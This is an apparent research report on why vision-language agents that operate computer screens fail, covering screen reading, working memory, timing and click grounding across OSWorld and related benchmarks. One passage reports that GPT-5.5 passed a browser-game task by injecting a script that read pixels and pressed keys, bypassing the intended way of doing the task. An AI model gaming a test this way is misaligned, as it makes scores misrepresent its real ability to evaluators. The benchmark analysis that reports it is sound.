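# Perception and memory as bottlenecks for vision-language agents that operate screens

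## How a screen agent works and where errors enter

A screen agent is a program that operates other software much as a person does, by looking at the display and using the mouse and keyboard. Its central component is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers also call these systems computer-use agents, or GUI agents, after the graphical user interfaces they work through. They are appealing because developers build most software for a person at a screen, and much of it has no API, the kind of connection that lets one program call another directly. Anthropic released a commercial screen agent in 2024, and OpenAI followed in 2025. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team at Huawei, 2026) gives their reported scores at release as 14.9% and 38.1% on OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop work. By late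 2026, the best score on a repaired version of that test was above 90%. On a successor test with far longer tasks, the best published rate of full completion was still under half.

The model can view the screen and move the pointer only through the harness, a layer of ordinary software. The harness captures the screen, sends the image to the model, stores any notes, and carries out whatever action the model writes back. Some harnesses also send the accessibility tree, a text list of on-screen elements that the operating system or browser provides for screen readers.

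### One small task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the total from a print shop's emailed receipt into an expense form, then submit the form. The inbox is on the screen and the form is open in another browser tab.

The harness captures the inbox and sends the image to the model with the instruction. The model has to recognize that the image shows a list of emails and that the third row is the receipt, a task called screen reading. It considers this together with the task state, which is the information from earlier steps that it needs to finish. So far, the task state is only that the total is unknown and the form is empty. The model chooses to open the receipt and outputs an action, such as a click 412 pixels across and 308 pixels down. Converting "the third row" into those coordinates is called grounding. The harness clicks and captures the screen again, and the loop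 restarts. Each round is a step, and the full record of the rounds is a trajectory.

The second screenshot shows the open email, with a subtotal of 43.00, tax of 3.44, and a total of 46.44. The agent has to read the right line and remember the number, because its next action is to switch tabs, which takes the receipt off the screen. The number then exists only in the agent's working memory, the information it carries from step to step within one task. The agent then clicks the amount box, types 46.44, checks what the box now contains, clicks Submit, and looks for a confirmation.

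Even here, the agent can fail in several ways. It may mistake the subtotal for the total. It may read 46.44 and type 46.64 two screens later. It may click the tax box instead of the amount box just above it. Or it may press Submit and report success while a red banner at the top of the page shows that a date is missing. In that last case, the agent correctly read everything it looked at but stopped looking too early. The subtotal error is perhaps the worst, because the agent can do every later step correctly and still reach a confirmation page after submitting the wrong amount.

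### Perception, state and decision as three functions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man, write this loop as three functions:

zₜ = V(oₜ)  (perception)

mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, zₜ, eₜ)  (state maintenance)

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Cₜ)  (decision)

The subscript t numbers the decisions. The agent receives an observation oₜ, here the screenshot, and V turns it into an interpretation zₜ, such as "receipt open, total 46.44". The update rule U combines the previous maintained state mₜ₋₁ with the new interpretation and any feedback eₜ from the preceding interaction, such as the harness's report that a click went through, to produce the new maintained state mₜ. The policy π then picks the action aₜ based on the observation, the maintained state and Cₜ, a set of candidates that some harnesses supply. In Pac-Man, these candidates are routes through the maze;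 on a desktop, the closest equivalent would be a list of clickable elements. V and π each have learned parameters, which the paper labels θ and φ. The agent never directly receives sₜ, the true state of the environment.

Much of the trouble starts because m appears on both sides of the second equation. If zₜ is wrong, the error enters mₜ, and U carries it into mₜ₊₁ and all later memory states. Wang and colleagues point out that misinterpretations can persist in this way and affect later decisions. A bad click is often easier to correct, since the next screenshot may show the wrong page and the agent can go back. A wrong number in memory gives the agent no such sign unless something sends it back to the receipt.

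A screen agent needs grounding and checking, but neither has its own equation. Grounding turns a decision, such as pressing "Export", into a position on the screen. It relies on V to find the button, and the result appears in the output aₜ. A Pac-Man agent doesn't need this step because it has only four directions to choose from, and deciding to go left is the same as going left. Checking involves π, V and U. For an agent to notice the red banner, π must choose to look, V must read the banner, and U must record that the form has not gone through. Attributing a missed banner to one of the three is therefore partly a matter of convention.

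Working agents also rarely compute the three functions separately. A single model receives one long context, containing the instruction, recent screenshots and a history of actions, and produces the next action. The openJiuwen harness, for example, keeps the last three screenshots in full and replaces each older one with a placeholder. The maintained state mₜ is then whatever remains in the context, and zₜ may exist only inside the network unless the model writes down what it read. An investigator therefore usually has to infer from the trajectory whether a failure began in V or in U, or design an experiment that separates the two.

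Then there is what the screenshot leaves out. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, split the true state of a desktop into five parts:

sₜ = (vₜ, hₜ, pₜ, rₜ, cₜ)

Here v is the visible interface, h is hidden application state, such as which box has the keyboard focus or what is on the clipboard, p is saved files and attachments, r is the condition of running processes, and c is the task context, including corrections and safety constraints. A screenshot is only a rendering of this state, oₜ = R(sₜ), and different states can look almost identical. For example, a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. Even a perfect V could not recover information missing from the image, so the agent has to remember it or take an action that brings it into view.

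Screen agents mostly receive still images, taken when they ask for them. Between one image and the next, a page may render late or a notification may cover a button. The openJiuwen Team adds that typed input can reach the wrong window and that a saved file can differ from what the application displays. A task may therefore fail because of the model's visual reasoning, the way the harness manages its context, or unexpected behavior in the environment. Success is also ambiguous, because an agent can reach the goal despite a misreading that happened not to matter, as Pillai and colleagues observe.

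### What makes a component the bottleneck

A bottleneck here means the component whose improvement alone would raise task success the most. This report examines the claim that perception (screen reading and grounding) and memory (keeping the task state correct) cause most of screen agents' failures, rather than planning or checking.

The direct way to find a bottleneck is to replace one component's output with the true answer, leave the rest of the agent unchanged, and measure how much the success rate improves. This is called oracle substitution. For example, if the receipt agent is given a correct transcript of every screen and completes hardly any more tasks than before, reading was not the bottleneck, even if the agent misread many screens in earlier runs.

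Counting mistakes in trajectories takes less work, but it measures something different. The agent that copies the subtotal and submits it without a second look would have succeeded if it had read the receipt perfectly, or if it had a habit of reopening the receipt before pressing Submit. An annotator who records the first mistake would classify this failure as a perception error, while one who records the last missed chance to catch it would classify it as a checking error, and neither is wrong. Two studies can therefore examine similar failures and report different leading causes.

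### Small error rates over many steps

If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the task succeeds 74% of the time over 30 steps and about 4% of the time over 318.

Those two lengths are realistic. Agents average about 30 steps on the original OSWorld, and *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 tool calls on the successor benchmark. To finish half of a set of 318-step tasks, an agent would need p = 0.9978, or one fatal error in about 460 steps. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on single screenshots and still be too unreliable for tasks this long.

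The formula is a rough guide, and its assumptions fail in ways that matter for the dispute over causes. Its biggest omission is probably recovery. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the probability of getting through each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 0.99, catching half the errors raises success over 318 steps from 4% to 20%. Catching nine in ten raises it to 73%, the same as cutting the error rate tenfold with no recovery. People often use pⁿ to argue for more accurate perception, but it supports better checking just as well.

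Errors also matter more at some steps than at others. Scrolling too far wastes a second, while picking the wrong one of two receipts makes the task fail. Tasks also differ in length, so using the average length to estimate the success rate can be misleading. If half the tasks take 30 steps and half take 606, the mean is 318. An agent with p = 0.99 would finish 4% of tasks if they all took 318 steps, but it finishes 37% of this mix.

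Errors also come in clusters. A model that cannot tell two similar icons apart will fail whenever it meets them and sail through the tasks where they never appear. For the same average p, clustering of this kind leaves more tasks completely finished than pⁿ predicts, because the errors pile up in the same places. It also makes retrying less useful. (The familiar worry that one mistake makes the next likelier is, oddly, absent from the formula, since the first mistake has already ended the task. It matters once an agent can recover or earn credit for part of the work.)

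The same arithmetic can identify the bottleneck. Suppose a task has 30 steps, and at each one the agent must both read the screen and track the task state correctly. If it reads correctly with probability 0.98 and tracks state correctly with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, it finishes 40% of tasks. Perfect reading would raise the completion rate to 74% and perfect state tracking would raise it to 55%, so reading is the bottleneck. These gains of 34 and 14 percentage points total less than the 60% of tasks that fail, because in 12% of all tasks the agent makes both kinds of error and fixing only one would not prevent failure.

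### OSWorld and its successor

Most of the widely cited results for screen agents come from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, 101 of which involve more than one application. A script grades each attempt by the machine's final state, so any route to the right result counts. Pillai and colleagues write that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24% in the original 2024 evaluation, and that leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026.

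OSWorld-Verified is the repaired version of OSWorld. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, had collected about 300 reported issues, including websites that had begun to block automated visitors. Some runs cover 361 tasks instead of 369, possibly because they skip the eight Google Drive tasks, which XLANG Lab warns may have setup problems.

The openJiuwen Team achieved the highest score on OSWorld-Verified in late 2026, 93.5%, by running Claude Opus 5 in their own harness. The strongest entry on the official leaderboard at the time had 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had 86.0%. Anthropic's own agent reached 83.4% with the same Opus 5. This ten-point difference between agents using the same model suggests that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the harness. The comparison is imperfect because each system ran only once, and openJiuwen's budget of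 100 actions counts operations on the interface but not file reads or shell commands.

With those free commands, an agent can get a good part of its OSWorld score without looking at much of the screen, so a high score isn't clear evidence that it perceives the screen well. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. About a tenth of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them. If a similar share remains in the current edition, differences between scores above 90% mean little.

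OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a human a median of about 1.6 hours each, and it attributes failures mainly to lost constraints, missed updates and skipped checks rather than to inaccurate clicking. In one task, a much longer version of the receipt example, the agent files a reimbursement claim using noisy receipts, bank records and emails, including an email that arrives while it is working.

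The benchmark has two metrics, which press reports and launch posts easily confuse. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every scoring checkpoint passes. Partial score is the average fraction of a task's checkpoints, about 27 per task, that an agent satisfies. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

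Later figures are higher, but they come from several releases of the benchmark. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a company that helped build the test, lists Claude Opus 5 first with 44.33% binary completion as of early December. The tracker Steel.dev, which labels the metric behind each published number, shows that 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.0% for Simular's agent Sai are partial scores. These can be mistaken for completion rates, but Sai finished 28.25% of its tasks. For the newest models, the laboratories' own pages, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, give only partial scores, on subsets that work without internet access.

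| System | Benchmark version | Binary completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 2.0 | 28.25% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.0, offline subset | – | 69.2% | Steel.dev |
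| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, offline subset | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline subset | – | 79.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline subset | – | 81.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline subset | – | 89.3% | Anthropic |

Neither Anthropic's comparison nor Snorkel AI's includes GPT-6.2 Astra. The jump to 89.3% is also larger than the actual progress since summer, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each score six or seven points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0.

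Small gaps between rows mean little. Snorkel AI's table has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same maximum effort, with 31.43% binary completion, and does not explain the difference. Vellum, a software vendor that reproduces Anthropic's September figures, gives 39.6% for the same model. With 108 tasks, sampling error alone is about five points on a figure near 44%. The 44.33% figure also does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so that row presumably averages several runs or leaves some tasks out. Still, the rise from 20.6% is too large for these discrepancies to explain.

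Comparing the two metrics gives a rough test of the independence assumption behind pⁿ. If the leading Opus 5 run had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently at its average rate of 77.67%, it would have finished about one task in a thousand, but it finished 44%. Failures evidently cluster in particular tasks. Since a finished task scores 100% by definition, the unfinished ones must have met about 60% of their checkpoints on average, compared with 43% for the best configuration in June. The typical failed run is now a workflow that the agent mostly carried out, with some requirement missing or wrong at the end. Neither metric shows whether a checkpoint failed because the agent misread a date or because it forgot the date ten screens later.

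## Reading the screen and noticing what changed

### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model works on a few thousand vectors computed from the screenshot, and computing them can lose detail. First, the harness or the model's provider shrinks any image that exceeds a size limit. A preprocessor then cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector and mixes in information from the other patches, so the vector for one corner of a button also reflects the rest of the button. Many designs then merge the vectors of neighboring patches to save computation. Finally, a small layer maps the results into the space the model uses for words. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the instruction and the history.

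Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models, merges 14×14-pixel patches in two-by-two groups, so each token covers 28×28 pixels. A 1920×1080 screenshot becomes about 2,650 tokens. A 16-pixel toolbar icon takes up a third of the area one token covers. At a random position, the icon fits within a single token only about one time in five, and otherwise it is split across two or four.

A 4K screenshot, 3840×2160, would cost about 10,600 tokens at full size. If the harness halves its width and height, the 16-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide and fills a twelfth of a token. A digit that was 8 pixels wide is now 4, and the difference between a 3 and an 8 comes down to a couple of pixels. (Many 4K desktops draw everything at double size to begin with, and then the halving does little harm.)

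These fractions give reason to expect trouble with small, similar icons, but they don't predict an error rate. A token is a vector with more than enough numbers to record a small icon, if the encoder has learned to keep it. Higher resolution also uses more context. Over a 318-step task, one 1080p screenshot per step adds up to about 840,000 tokens, and 4K would quadruple that.

Zooming in is the remedy that takes less compute. If the harness crops a 480×270 region from the original screenshot and enlarges it fourfold, the icon becomes 64 pixels wide and covers about five tokens. This adds one more 1080p image for the model to process. The crop has to come from the original because enlarging a shrunken copy doesn't restore lost detail. The agent also has to detect that a region may be worth enlarging.

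Many misreadings concern the state of the program, and a sharper image may not help much with these. In each of the following examples, nearly every pixel matches what the agent expected. An agent opens the "File" menu, but another window takes the focus and the menu closes. The agent then clicks where "Export" was and hits the document underneath. In a spreadsheet, a thin border marks the selected cell, and an agent that mistakes C8 for C7 types a correct figure into the wrong row. An agent fills in a web form, misses the small gray "Saving…" in the corner, and closes the tab before the save finishes.

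### Telling what an action did

To check whether its last action worked, the agent must compare the screen before and after, find the difference, and decide whether the action caused it. An ordinary program can subtract one image from the other and list the changed pixels, but it can't tell that a vanished asterisk in the title bar matters more than a blinking cursor. A vision-language model might be able to tell, but it must first detect the missing asterisk by comparing two sets of 2,650 tokens that are otherwise almost the same.

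Desktop-Delta Bench, which Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA completed in July 2026, tests this ability in isolation. People carried out office tasks on Ubuntu while a recorder saved ten frames per second and every mouse and keyboard event. For most actions, the benchmark pairs the last frame before a one-second window with the first frame after it. The model sees both frames but not the task, and must identify the kind of action (click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command) and its details, such as the exact keys. A second person reviewed all 2,732 candidate pairs and removed those that more than one action could explain, leaving 1,550. The remaining pairs are therefore probably clearer than the screen changes an agent sees in live use.

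A second test has 463 items, each with three shuffled screenshots taken seconds or minutes apart, which the model must put in order. In 105 items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, which simulates a stale window or the wrong version of a file. The model must identify the decoy and order the other two, but it isn't told which items contain a decoy. Each item therefore has twelve possible answers, so random guessing succeeds 8.3% of the time.

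The 50 recordings target three kinds of failure. State verification covers changes that depend on exact position or are hidden, such as whether an edit survived saving and reopening. Source and item tracking covers tasks like deleting only the true duplicate of an invoice. Context-aware control covers late corrections, interruptions and cases where the agent should stop.

The table gives each model's results at its higher reasoning setting, with no task description in the ordering test. Macro F1 is an accuracy measure averaged over the five kinds of action, so clicks do not dominate it even though they make up 71% of the pairs. A model that always answers "click" would score 0.166.

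| Model | Three related screenshots ordered | Decoy identified | Decoy identified and other two ordered | Kind of action (macro F1) | Exact keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 91.4% | 59.0% | 0.793 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.750 | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 86.7% | 44.8% | 0.776 | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.0% | 44.8% | 23.8% | 0.754 | 38.4% |
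| MiniMax M3 | 37.4% | 83.8% | 44.8% | 0.633 | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% | 0.562 | 8.0% |
| Holo 3.1 | 32.1% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 0.535 | 5.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 27.9% | 81.0% | 40.0% | 0.476 | 12.5% |

Most of the stronger models are much better at identifying a decoy screenshot that doesn't belong than at putting screenshots in order. Giving them the task description widened that gap, raising decoy identification by an average of 6.9 points and lowering accuracy on ordinary ordering by an average of 2.2. More reasoning changed the scores by at most 4.5 points. MiniMax M3 and GLM-4.6V often repeated the order in which they received the screenshots, which accounts for 38% to 46% of their wrong answers. The four closed models did worst on recordings in which an instruction changed partway through, where the best average was 47.7%.

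On single actions, the best models recognize clicks almost perfectly (F1 of 0.96) but key commands much less well (0.66), presumably because a shortcut such as Ctrl+S may barely change the screen. Pillai and colleagues also cite results from EvoGUI, a similar benchmark built from browser recordings, where resolution made no difference to failures of this kind.

It is less clear how much this weakness limits a working agent. Holo 3.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash have reported scores of 80.4% and 83% on OSWorld-Verified, yet Gemini orders twice as many of the screenshot sets correctly. Evidently an agent can finish most short desktop tasks without being good at ordering screenshots. One reason may be that a live agent has a record of its last action and only has to recognize the expected result, while in the screenshot-ordering benchmark it has to infer the action. The comparison doesn't cover tasks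 of several hundred steps, and the ordering benchmark predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### Following identical objects

Sometimes the two frames look alike, and only the movement between them shows what changed. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, isolate this case with VET-Bench, a set of 100 synthetic videos released in March. Half show a ball hidden under one of three identical cups, and half show a queen among three face-down cards. Each video then shows five swaps, and no single frame reveals the final position of the ball or queen. Each swap lasts two seconds so that a model sampling one frame per second can still follow it.

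Every off-the-shelf model scored near chance (33%), with Gemini 3 Pro at 34% and Gemini 3 Flash at 30%. Most models were nearly perfect when no cups were swapped, but their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap, and even with only two cups they did no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on an older set of real shell-game videos, but some of the cups in those videos were transparent or visibly different, which hid the problem. On the 65 clips with three identical cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

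Liu and Lee also prove that tracking k identical objects through a video is NC¹-complete for any fixed k of five or more. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it. The proof has two halves:

- **Tracking is in NC¹.** If objects move only a short way between frames and stay far enough apart, each pair of neighboring frames determines one rearrangement of the objects. A circuit can combine these rearrangements two at a time, like a knockout tournament, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.
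- **Tracking is as hard as anything in NC¹.** A known NC¹-complete problem asks whether a list of swaps among five items puts everything back where it started. Any such list can become a video, with one short clip per swap, so a method that could track the objects would solve that problem too.

The transformers behind these models have a fixed number of layers. When a transformer answers in a single pass, its computation falls within a complexity class called TC⁰, which most theorists conjecture is strictly smaller than the class NC¹. If they are right, no transformer can track five identical objects through videos of every length without intermediate steps.

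The theorem does not explain the scores, because it concerns five or more objects and swap sequences of unlimited length, while the models failed with three cups and five swaps. They also failed with two cups, where the task is only to tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which lies within TC⁰. The limit does not apply to a model that writes down intermediate positions, as a screen agent can between steps. It also does not apply when the objects look different, since the model can then find the right one by its appearance. Most things on a desktop have labels, so the closest everyday cases are probably things like identical windows or game pieces that change places.

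Molmo2, an open model already trained to track objects, performed at chance when it answered directly. Liu and Lee fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples to list the object's coordinates for every half second of video and then answer from the last entry, which raised its accuracy to 91%. Writing out intermediate steps helps only if the model reads each one correctly from the video. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote out fluent sequences of swaps, but they included swaps that never happened.

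### When the screen moves before the click

In Task 052 of OSWorld 2.0, a user wants the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris. A promotional pop-up covers the search results on the travel site and drifts around the screen. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot and takes a few seconds to decide what to do, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. The next screenshot shows the pop-up somewhere else, and the agent misses again in the same way.

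*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for this delay, which seems too strong, because one run of Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. In principle, an agent could aim ahead of the movement, try the Escape key, or open the booking page by its address. GPT-5.5 completed half of the benchmark's six tasks with continuously changing screens, compared with 13% of tasks overall. But success on these tasks is poor evidence of good timing, because in at least one of them, a browser game, GPT-5.5 injected a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

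Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *One Step, Four Clocks* that the total delay does not show where a response went wrong. A message may vanish before any screenshot captures it. The agent may base its pending decision on an old screenshot when a newer one exists. The screen may change after the agent has settled on an action but before the application receives it, or the action may arrive after the deadline. These failures need different fixes. In one of their tasks, the agent must click a moving balloon. At speeds of 4 pixels per second and above, it never succeeded when it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the harness updated the pending click to the latest observed position, success rose to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. The task is artificial, but it closely resembles the pop-up.

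*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents perform when the screen keeps changing while they reason. It has 50 tasks with time limits, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. The harness marks the clickable elements in advance, so imprecise clicking has little effect on the results. When the environment ran without pausing, the best success rate was 44%, and GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, succeeded in all three attempts on 36% of tasks. Pausing the environment while the model reasoned raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 from 14% to 70% and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 24% to 70%.

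Pausing the clock is close to an oracle substitution for speed, and it raises Opus 5's score by 56 points. Some of that gain comes from removing server delays, so Tang and colleagues also ran the clock by output, advancing it one second for every 64 tokens generated. Opus 5 then reached 30%. More reasoning helped all six models tested when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when thinking used up time.

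In games, people acted every 0.87 seconds and won 72% of the time, while agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds and the best one won 32%. But acting quickly did not guarantee success for people either. On the websites, they succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, possibly because they needed longer to take in unfamiliar rules.

It is debatable whether any of this is a failure of perception, because delay can lower scores even when models don't have to read a screen. RealtimeBench, a different benchmark with almost the same name, gives models a text description of each game instead of pixels. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response and averaged 1.5 points out of 100 with the games running, while a much faster and weaker model averaged 13.5. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol was ahead in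 five of the six.

### Looking more often and looking again

Most harnesses wait for a fixed time after each action and then take the next screenshot. *cua-speedrun* (2026) profiles two of them and finds a two-second sleep in both, which accounts for most of the latency outside the model. The agent gets a half-drawn page if the wait is too short and can miss a brief message if it is too long. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) builds 149 desktop tasks around such in-between states.

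Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, count how often timing goes wrong on ordinary desktop work. In 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks with a standard harness, the agent took 9.6% of its screenshots too early, before the previous action had finished taking effect. Another 17.4% of steps had a stale action, one that suited the screenshot but no longer suited the screen when the harness executed it. They then compared three remedies, with the same model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, in each:

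| Harness | Early screenshots | Stale actions | Success on OSWorld-Verified | Success on changing web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | 9.6% | 17.4% | 66.3% | 39.5% |
| Extra frames from between steps | 3.5% | 8.9% | 63.0% | 37.4% |
| Check of the target just before each click | 7.1% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 33.3% |
| Continuous watcher | 2.6% | 8.3% | 68.0% | 44.2% |

Extra frames let the agent see what happened between steps, but they raised the cost of model calls by 52% without improving success. Checking the target before a click backfired on pages with live content, because comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. NightWatch is a small model that follows the screen at ten frames per second. It can cancel the agent's reasoning when a dialog appears, discard a click whose target has disappeared, and request the next screenshot once the page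 has settled. It cut the time spent outside reasoning by a third.

Su and colleagues' desktop results suggest that the gap between perception and action is not the central bottleneck they call it. The watcher removed half of the stale actions and most of the early screenshots, but success rose by only 1.7 points, well within the variation between runs. Many of the stale actions were probably harmless, since the watcher discarded only 0.03 pending actions per task. The gain on changing web pages was larger, at 4.7 points, but two implementations of the fixed-wait baseline differed by more than that, with the second scoring 33.3%. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the watcher made no difference to success on those pages.

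Eleven of the desktop tasks failed in every run, with and without the watcher, mostly because the agent ended the task itself with an incorrect result. Better timing does little for an agent that stops too soon, but a check after each action might help. Before acting, the agent states what should change on the screen. After acting, it waits for the page to settle, looks for that change and for anything unexpected, such as an error banner, and only then records the action as done. Since the harness sends a new screenshot anyway, this first check adds only a few words. Confirming an effect that isn't visible takes extra steps, such as reopening a file the agent has just saved. Agents currently do little checking of this kind. Across the models whose activity *OSWORLD 2.0* breaks down, verification was the main activity in 9.8% of five-step stretches, and recovery and repair together took less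 than 7% of any model's effort.

A careless check can do harm, however. Suppose 99% of actions work, and the agent misjudges the result 5% of the time in either direction. Out of 10,000 actions, it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 failures, but it will also flag 495 actions that worked. About five in six alarms are false, and an agent that repeats the action after each one will submit some forms twice. A second check with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about 25 and still confirm 90 of the real failures, provided its errors are independent of those in the first check. Opening the list of submitted forms comes much closer to that independence than having the same model look at the same screenshot again, which provides hardly any.

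## Turning an intended target into a click

Grounding, which turns a decision such as pressing "Export" into a position on the screen, is a function that takes a screenshot s and an instruction i and returns a point:

g(s, i) = (x, y)

To score it, an annotator first draws a box around the target. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the box:

xₘᵢₙ ≤ x ≤ xₘₐₓ and yₘᵢₙ ≤ y ≤ yₘₐₓ

If a model returns a box instead of a point, the scorer usually uses the box's center as the click point. A click one pixel outside the target counts as a miss, just as a click on the wrong side of the screen does.

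An error of a few pixels can make a click miss. Suppose the real screen is 1920 pixels wide and the harness shrinks the image to 1280 before sending it to the model. A 16-pixel icon centered at (1200, 600) on the real screen is centered at (800, 400) in the smaller image. The model answers (806, 400), 6 pixels too far right. The harness multiplies by 1.5 to undo the shrinking and clicks at (1209, 600), which is 9 pixels from the icon's center. The icon extends only 8 pixels from its center, so the click misses. With a full-size image, a 6-pixel error would still have put the click on the icon.

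The conversion can also go wrong by itself, because models use different conventions for coordinates. EvalScope's *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a documentation page for a model-testing tool, describes three: fractions between 0 and 1, thousandths of the screen's width and height, and pixels of the resized image. If a harness reads the 800 in this example as thousandths, it clicks at 1536, which is 336 pixels too far right. EvalScope's scorer infers the convention from the size of the numbers and treats values up to 1000 as thousandths. As documented, this rule would move a correct pixel answer of (500, 300) to halfway across the screen, so a model could lose points even when it located the target correctly. The documentation calls the rule safe because every screenshot is at least 1920 pixels wide, but coordinates on a wide screenshot can still be below 1000.

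### Three ways to output a position

Most current models write coordinates as text, one digit after another. This needs no extra components and can name any point on the screen. But ordinary supervised training penalizes wrong digits without regard to how far the click lands from the target. If the correct coordinate is 400, 399 has three wrong digits and 480 has only one, although 399 would hit almost any button and 480 probably would not. The training target is also usually the exact center of the element. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTA1* that this penalizes valid clicks elsewhere on the button.

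Numbered marks turn the problem into multiple choice. A detector finds the clickable elements, the harness draws a numbered box over each one, and the model answers with a number. The harness then clicks the center of that box, so the model never handles coordinates. This fails if the detector misses the element, because the right answer then has no number. On a crowded toolbar, the labels can cover the icons they identify. Some targets aren't elements, such as the gap between two letters or a spot on a drawing canvas. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a test of simple clicks, GPT-4o with OmniParser, a widely used detector, located 92.3% of desktop text targets but only 60.9% of desktop icons.

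A third approach reads the position from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of its output draws on each patch of the image. GUI-Actor trains one special output to attend to the patches that cover the target, and clicks there. Patch size limits the precision of this approach. If each patch covers 28×28 pixels, and the agent clicks the center of the patch that contains the middle of a 16-pixel icon, it hits the icon about a third of the time, since (16/28)² = 0.33. A usable system therefore needs a finer step. *Seg2Click* (2026) predicts a mask that marks each pixel as clickable or not. With the same small base model, it scores 47.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a hard test described below, compared with 42.2% for GUI-Actor alone and 45.9% with an added verifier.

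It is hard to say how much the output format matters. *GroundAnything* (2026), which predicts positions in parallel instead of token by token, scored 76.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 65.3% for its own token-by-token baseline. But Seg2Click's largest version, which uses Qwen3.5-9B, reaches only 55.2%, while *BiGrounder* (2026) lists 65.2% for plain Qwen3.5-9B on the same test. The two papers probably used different image sizes or prompts. If so, the test setup can matter as much as the format.

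### Two tests and how fast scores rose

Early tests made grounding look nearly solved. ScreenSpot, from 2024, has 1,272 instructions for phones, desktops and websites, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Many of its screenshots show only part of a screen, and its average target covers 2% of the image, equivalent to a square about 200 pixels wide on a 1080p screen. By early 2025, models were passing 90% on ScreenSpot-v2, the corrected edition. GroundAnything reaches 95.6%.

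Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) made the problem look much harder with *ScreenSpot-Pro*. They asked people with at least five years' experience in programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to work as usual. When one of these experts pressed a shortcut key, the screen froze, and the expert drew a box around a target and wrote an instruction for it. They collected 1,581 instructions this way, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. Most of the screens were larger than 1080p, some spanned two monitors, and display scaling was off, so everything was small. The average target covers 0.07% of the image. If a harness shrinks the image to 1080p, a square target of that size is 38 pixels wide and covers the area of about two image tokens.

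In those first results, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets, and GPT-4o hit 0.8%. OS-Atlas hit 28.1% of the targets with text but only 4.0% of bare icons. Size is part of the reason, but Li and colleagues note that professional programs assume the user knows the icons, and that many of these icons rarely occur in the models' web training data. A model can perceive such an icon clearly and still fail to connect it with a command such as "extrude".

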